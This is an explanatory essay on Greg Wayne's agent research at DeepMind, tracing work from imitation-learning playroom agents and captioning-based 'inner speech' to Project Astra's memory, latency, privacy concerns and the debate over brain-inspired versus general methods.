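Agents that learn by imitation copy people's mistakes along with their skills. The recordings included misspellings, clumsy movements and lapses of attention, and Abramson and colleagues expected that agents would have to learn from human judgements to do better. As a first step, they trained a network to predict whether a human judge would call an episode a success. Its accuracy on single episodes by the best agent was only 62%, where guessing would score 50%. But its estimates of each agent's overall success rate were close to those of the human judges.

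The team trained agents on human judgements in a 2022 successor, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People watched recordings of agents and marked the moments when an agent moved towards or away from its goal. The team trained a reward model on these marks, then used reinforcement learning to train the agents to score well on it. The agents improved, including in live sessions with people.

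### Learning to describe what they see

A child hears a limited amount of speech but sees the world all day. *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition* (Yan, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022), on which Wayne was the last of ten authors, is about using plentiful visual experience to make up for limited language. It was inspired by inner speech, the way people silently put what they see into words. The researchers had about two billion uncaptioned images from the playhouse and paid people to describe 78,000 of them.

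One network learned to write a caption y for an image x, and another tried to redraw the image from the caption alone. For images without a human caption, training tried to raise this score:

score = E[ log p(x | y) ] − KL[ q(y | x) ‖ p(y) ]

The first part is high when the caption contains enough information to redraw the image. The second part lowers the score when the network's captions, q(y | x), differ from the way people normally write captions, p(y). Without this penalty, the network could develop a private code. MERLIN's training objective has the same two parts, but MERLIN summarised a scene as a list of numbers instead of a sentence. With the uncaptioned images, the network did as well as one that learned only from three times as many human captions.

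The main test used a toy drum. Yan and colleagues removed every caption that mentioned or showed a drum, and every recording in which someone had asked for one, so drums appeared only in the background. They then added back as few as 150 captions about drums. While the agent learned tasks with other objects by imitation, the caption network described what the agent was seeing, and the agent learned to produce and recognise those descriptions. The agent could then pick up a drum, bring it to someone and answer questions about it, although nobody had shown it a task with a drum.

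The agent already knew how to lift and carry things, so it probably learned from the captions which object the word "drum" referred to. "Inner speech" is a generous name for this, because the captions shaped the agent during training and it did not talk itself through a task as a person might.

### Text or interaction?

The playroom papers give several reasons for learning language through interaction. Human language developed among people who were acting together. Interaction also ties words to things an agent can see and do, which philosophers and psychologists call grounding. A practical reason is that a household robot or personal assistant has to connect what people say with what is going on around it.

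The main objection is the success of large language models, which shows that an AI system does not need a body, or a shared room, to become very good at language. In 2020, Abramson and colleagues acknowledged that larger models and more text had produced "sometimes astonishing" results, though they doubted that size and data were a complete recipe for general intelligence. Models trained mostly on text have since become fluent in conversation and can write software and answer questions on almost any subject, while the 2020 playroom agent had a vocabulary of about 550 words.

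A narrower argument still holds, that text leaves out acting in real time. A written account of someone fetching a toy does not record where they looked, when they stopped or how they corrected a bad grip. The 2020 agent had to choose an action 15 times a second, and often the right choice was to do nothing. Better prediction also did not reliably make the agents better at acting. The versions that had practised with the discriminator predicted what people did in new recordings less accurately, but carried out requests better. The Interactive Agents Team saw a similar mismatch in 2021 and contrasted it with language, where better prediction usually goes with better performance.

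This shows that an agent needs some experience of acting, or recordings of it, but not that it has to learn language that way too. The playroom agents relied on the method behind language models, copying a very large amount of human behaviour. They mainly lacked a supply of recordings as large as the internet's supply of text.

Developers have since found that they can teach a model to act after it has learned language. By late 2026, they commonly built robot controllers by training a large multimodal model further on recorded actions, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini Robotics in 2025. Research on simulated animals had made less progress towards general skills. In September 2025, Almani and colleagues could cite only one model that had learned several different motor tasks, the virtual rat from 2019.

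## What changed in his work and statements as large language models advanced?

The playroom agents learned language and action together, but Wayne's next agent, Project Astra, started from a model that could already talk. Google first showed Astra in May 2024. It connects the Gemini family of multimodal models to live video and sound, so a person can point a phone at something and talk with the agent about it. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is unrelated.) Wayne discussed the project in two interviews in December 2024, one with Fry and one with MIT Technology Review.

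### Where the idea came from

According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind unveils Project Astra as next generation AI assistant*, which covers the Fry interview, Project Astra grew out of a wider effort to build what Wayne called a "proto artificial general intelligence". He meant a system that would convince technically informed people that machines can achieve general intelligence, which is a lower bar than general intelligence itself. The team began with a two-week hackathon. Early versions took seven seconds to answer and interpreted visual and audio input poorly.

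In MIT Technology Review's *Google's new Project Astra could be generative AI's killer app*, Wayne said he pitched Astra to his mother as an AI with "eyes, ears, and a voice" that could go anywhere with her and help with anything, though it was "not there yet". He told Fry that Astra was "like a little parrot on your shoulder", a comparison that Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra* used to advertise the episode. Older assistants waited for a command, such as a request to play a song. Astra sees what its user sees, so the two can talk about it.

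### How Astra remembers and why delay matters

Astra takes in roughly one camera image per second. Separate networks encode the images and sound and pass them directly to Gemini, which generates a reply. Other software coordinates these parts and uses Google Search, Lens or Maps when the reply needs outside information. Many earlier voice assistants turned speech into text first, which discards the speaker's accent and tone. Astra skips that step, and Wayne said this made conversation more natural and helped with accents and pronunciation.

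It has two kinds of memory. The first is a detailed record of the last ten minutes, made up of sound and one image per second. Google DeepMind had extended this record from 45 seconds in the seven months since May 2024. For the second, a separate system works between sessions to summarise what was relevant, including the user's preferences, and keeps the summary for later conversations.

A slow reply is especially annoying when the conversation is about something in view, because after seven seconds the user may have pointed the phone at something else. According to PPC Land, the team cut the delay in three ways. They put the parts of the system in the same computer cluster so that data travelled a shorter distance. They had Astra start preparing an answer before the user finished speaking. They also improved its detection of the end of a sentence, because an assistant seems sluggish if it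 waits too long and interrupts people if it doesn't wait long enough. The team was also working on letting Astra listen while it talked.

Wayne acknowledged that Astra still struggled in noisy places, could not always tell one voice from another, and sometimes denied being able to see. PPC Land reports that encouragement from the user often fixed the denials, while MediaPost's *Google's Project Astra Shows Possibilities In Consumer Privacy For Advertising* reports that they could happen despite encouragement.

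MIT Technology Review's reporter saw other faults in a live demonstration. Astra twice greeted its product manager in Mandarin, though she wanted English. When asked to list the spices in a curry recipe, it left out turmeric and curry leaves until she told it to look again. The reporter found these mistakes easy to correct by talking to Astra, but saw nothing comparable to Google's promotional video, in which Astra remembered where someone had left her glasses.

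### Privacy, safety and risk

An assistant that remembers ten minutes of video also records passersby. According to PPC Land's account of the interview, which also mentions user consent, people can view and delete their recordings. When someone deletes a recording, the system rebuilds all its information about that user. This suggests that Astra keeps personal information in records and summaries rather than in Gemini's weights, where it would be much harder to find and remove.

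Those controls protect the person wearing the glasses more than everyone else in the room. Maria Liakata, a language model researcher, told MIT Technology Review she worried that people could be monitored without their consent. Bodhisattwa Majumder of the Allen Institute for AI wanted users to be able to see and correct what such a system had learned about them, and complained that Google had not explained how Astra worked. *Don’t View Google’s Project Astra Through Rose Colored Glasses*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited Google Glass, the wearable camera that Google launched in 2013 and gave up two years later after many people found it invasive.

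Wayne does not reply to these critics in the published accounts. When MIT Technology Review raised misuse, Dawn Bloxwich, Google DeepMind's director of responsible development, answered that the company could change a product quickly or withdraw it. Wayne's own comments were about testing. He told Fry that "people need to use it and tell us how they feel about it", and said the team had trusted testers.

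Wayne has made no known statement on alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend) or on catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's chapter list for the Fry episode also has no heading for safety or privacy. He may have unpublished views on these subjects.

### Compared with his earlier work

Wayne's approach to memory changed least. Like the differentiable neural computer and MERLIN, Astra stores information outside a network's weights and uses it later. But MERLIN had to compress each moment as it happened, while Astra can keep ten minutes in detail before selecting what to summarise.

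This arrangement resembles a well-known theory of the brain, in which the hippocampus stores events quickly and the cortex gradually learns general patterns from them. Wayne may not have had the theory in mind. An engineer with limited storage could arrive at the same design without knowing any neuroscience, and the accounts of his interviews don't report him making the comparison.

Prediction is still the main source of learning, but the systems learn to predict different things. MERLIN predicted its own observations and rewards. Gemini acquired most of its abilities by predicting what comes next in a huge body of existing material, much of it text, before Wayne's team connected it to a camera.

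Astra can perceive its surroundings but has no body, so its user carries it around and chooses what it sees. The playhouse agent needed several observations a second to move around and handle objects, while Astra uses one a second. That rate is often enough for discussing a row of wine bottles, but it is far too slow for catching a falling bottle.

The biggest change was in language. The first playroom agent knew only a few hundred words, while Astra spoke roughly 20 languages in December 2024 and could switch between them mid-conversation. Wayne and his colleagues had argued that an agent should learn language by interacting with people in a shared world, but Astra learned language before it interacted with people in this way.

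Some of the playroom method survived. Praveen Srinivasan, another co-lead, told MIT Technology Review that "a long time ago" the team hired a cocktail expert to talk them through making drinks, recorded the conversations and trained their first model on them. The playroom researchers collected their data in a very similar way. Some of the same people were involved too. Google DeepMind's 2024 acknowledgements for Astra include Chen Yan and Federico Carnevale, who are listed first and second on the paper on inner speech.

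PPC Land's summary does not mention neuroscience, although Wayne's earlier papers cited the hippocampus at length. This omission is weak evidence that his views changed, because Fry and Wayne spent about eleven minutes on the inspiration for Astra and a summary leaves most of that out. The systems he built clearly changed, but the published accounts do not report him saying that he had changed his mind about the brain or about how agents should learn language. He may have concluded that language models were the better route, or he may simply have used the best model his employer had.

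### What became of Astra

In May 2025 Wayne described Astra as "kind of the concept car of a universal AI assistant" (Pierce, *Google’s ‘universal AI assistant’ prototype can now do stuff for you*). Carmakers build concept cars to try out features and seldom sell them, and Google has treated Astra similarly. That same month, Google reported in *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* that it had been moving Astra's video understanding, screen sharing and memory into Gemini Live, the voice mode of its Gemini app.

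The main new feature that year was Astra's ability to speak without a prompt. "Astra can choose when to talk based on events it sees," Wayne told Pierce. For example, he said, it might point out a student's homework mistake as it happened instead of waiting to be asked to check the page. The playroom agents also had to learn when to do nothing, but the choice is harder when the user may not want help. Hassabis called the skill "reading the room" and said nobody would use an assistant that kept interrupting.

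Google DeepMind also developed a version of Astra for blind and partially sighted people with Aira, a company that connects them to human guides by video. Braille Monitor (2025) described the trial's conditions. An Aira employee silently followed every session and could step in if the system made something up. The trial did not allow outdoor navigation, partly for safety, and it excluded Illinois and Texas because of their privacy laws. These precautions are better evidence of how far the developers trusted Astra than the promotional videos are.

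In April 2026, Google DeepMind still described Astra as a research prototype with a limited number of testers. Competitors had matched many of its features by then or soon after. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a September report on a Chinese multimodal model, describes an assistant that watches and listens, speaks up when something happens, and remembers facts about its user between conversations. The user must specify in advance which events it should watch for, so the assistant relies less on its own judgement than in Wayne's homework example.

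### Did language models make the brain unnecessary?

Wayne's career could serve as evidence that general methods overtook brain-inspired ones. He spent years on agents with memory systems partly inspired by the hippocampus, and then he got a far more capable assistant from a general-purpose language model. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that this is the usual pattern in AI. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision built their own ideas about how thinking works into their systems, and that general methods with more computing power eventually beat those systems.

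Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, went further in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. As the title indicates, he thinks general intelligence needs no further fundamental discoveries. He knows the evidence well because he watched OpenAI's models improve from GPT-3 to the reasoning models, but he also helped run the programme whose approach he was defending.

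A researcher can doubt that human text is enough without wanting more neuroscience. On Google DeepMind's podcast, David Silver, who led its work on the game-playing system AlphaZero, contrasted an "era of human data" with a coming "era of experience". AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became better than any person. Silver therefore proposes to overcome the limits of human data with more reinforcement learning, which is a general method.

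The case for drawing on the brain rests on what general methods still do badly. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues, including Marblestone, Kording and Lillicrap, made this case in 2023 under the name NeuroAI. They pointed out that language is a recent addition to abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, such as moving through a changing world and coping with surprises. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a system that talks fluently could fail completely. In this test, an artificial animal has to match a living one at what the animal does naturally. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

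That shows there is something left to achieve, but it doesn't show that brain research is the way to achieve it. Robots may improve with more recordings of movement, much as language models improved with more text.

In January 2026, Hassabis, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, told Kantrowitz (2026) that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He said AI also needed better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the material a model can consider at one time. In April, when he was still chief executive of DeepMind, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as the unsolved problems on the way to general intelligence, which he expected around 2030.

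Continual learning means learning from experience after the main training ends. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before they release it. If they later train it only on new material, it tends to lose older skills, because the same weights store the old and the new. People also forget, but learning to drive doesn't make them worse at cooking.

DeepMind has drawn on neuroscience for a related problem before. Its Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games, stored moments from past play and trained on random samples of them, so that recent experience did not dominate its training. Its designers called this "experience replay" biologically inspired, because the hippocampus appears to replay past events during rest. Yet the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the same technique in the early 1990s to make robots learn faster. DeepMind's researchers may have taken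 the idea from neuroscience, or neuroscience may have made them more confident in an idea they already had.

Assistants released since Hassabis's remarks have mostly worked around the problem. The memory in *Qwen3.8-Omni* consists of recorded dialogue, working notes and selected facts about the user, and its optional visual memory stores written descriptions of what the camera saw. None of this requires changing the model's weights. An assistant can use such notes to remember a nut allergy, but it is less clear that they could make it better at following one user's unusual speech, which is more a skill than a fact.

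The designers of these systems still borrow their categories from the study of human memory. *LightMem-Ego* (2026) presents an assistant with separate stores for the present moment, recent events, long-term episodes and general routines. The paper reports that other products, including Gemini Live, generally lack such an explicit hierarchy. The assistant's own developers based this comparison on public descriptions, so it does not show that the hierarchy works better.

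Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chair. The change followed model delays and a string of prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. His successor is Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had appeared with Wayne in the 2019 podcast episode on neuroscience. Kavukcuoglu led work on the Deep Q-Network, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. A trained neuroscientist no longer runs the lab day to day, but the reported reasons for the change were unrelated to neuroscience.

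Researchers have also continued to apply ideas from AI to the study of the brain, as Eckstein and Stachenfeld's late-2026 podcast episode illustrates. Wayne did so in the virtual rat paper he co-wrote, which came out in 2024, the year Google unveiled Astra.
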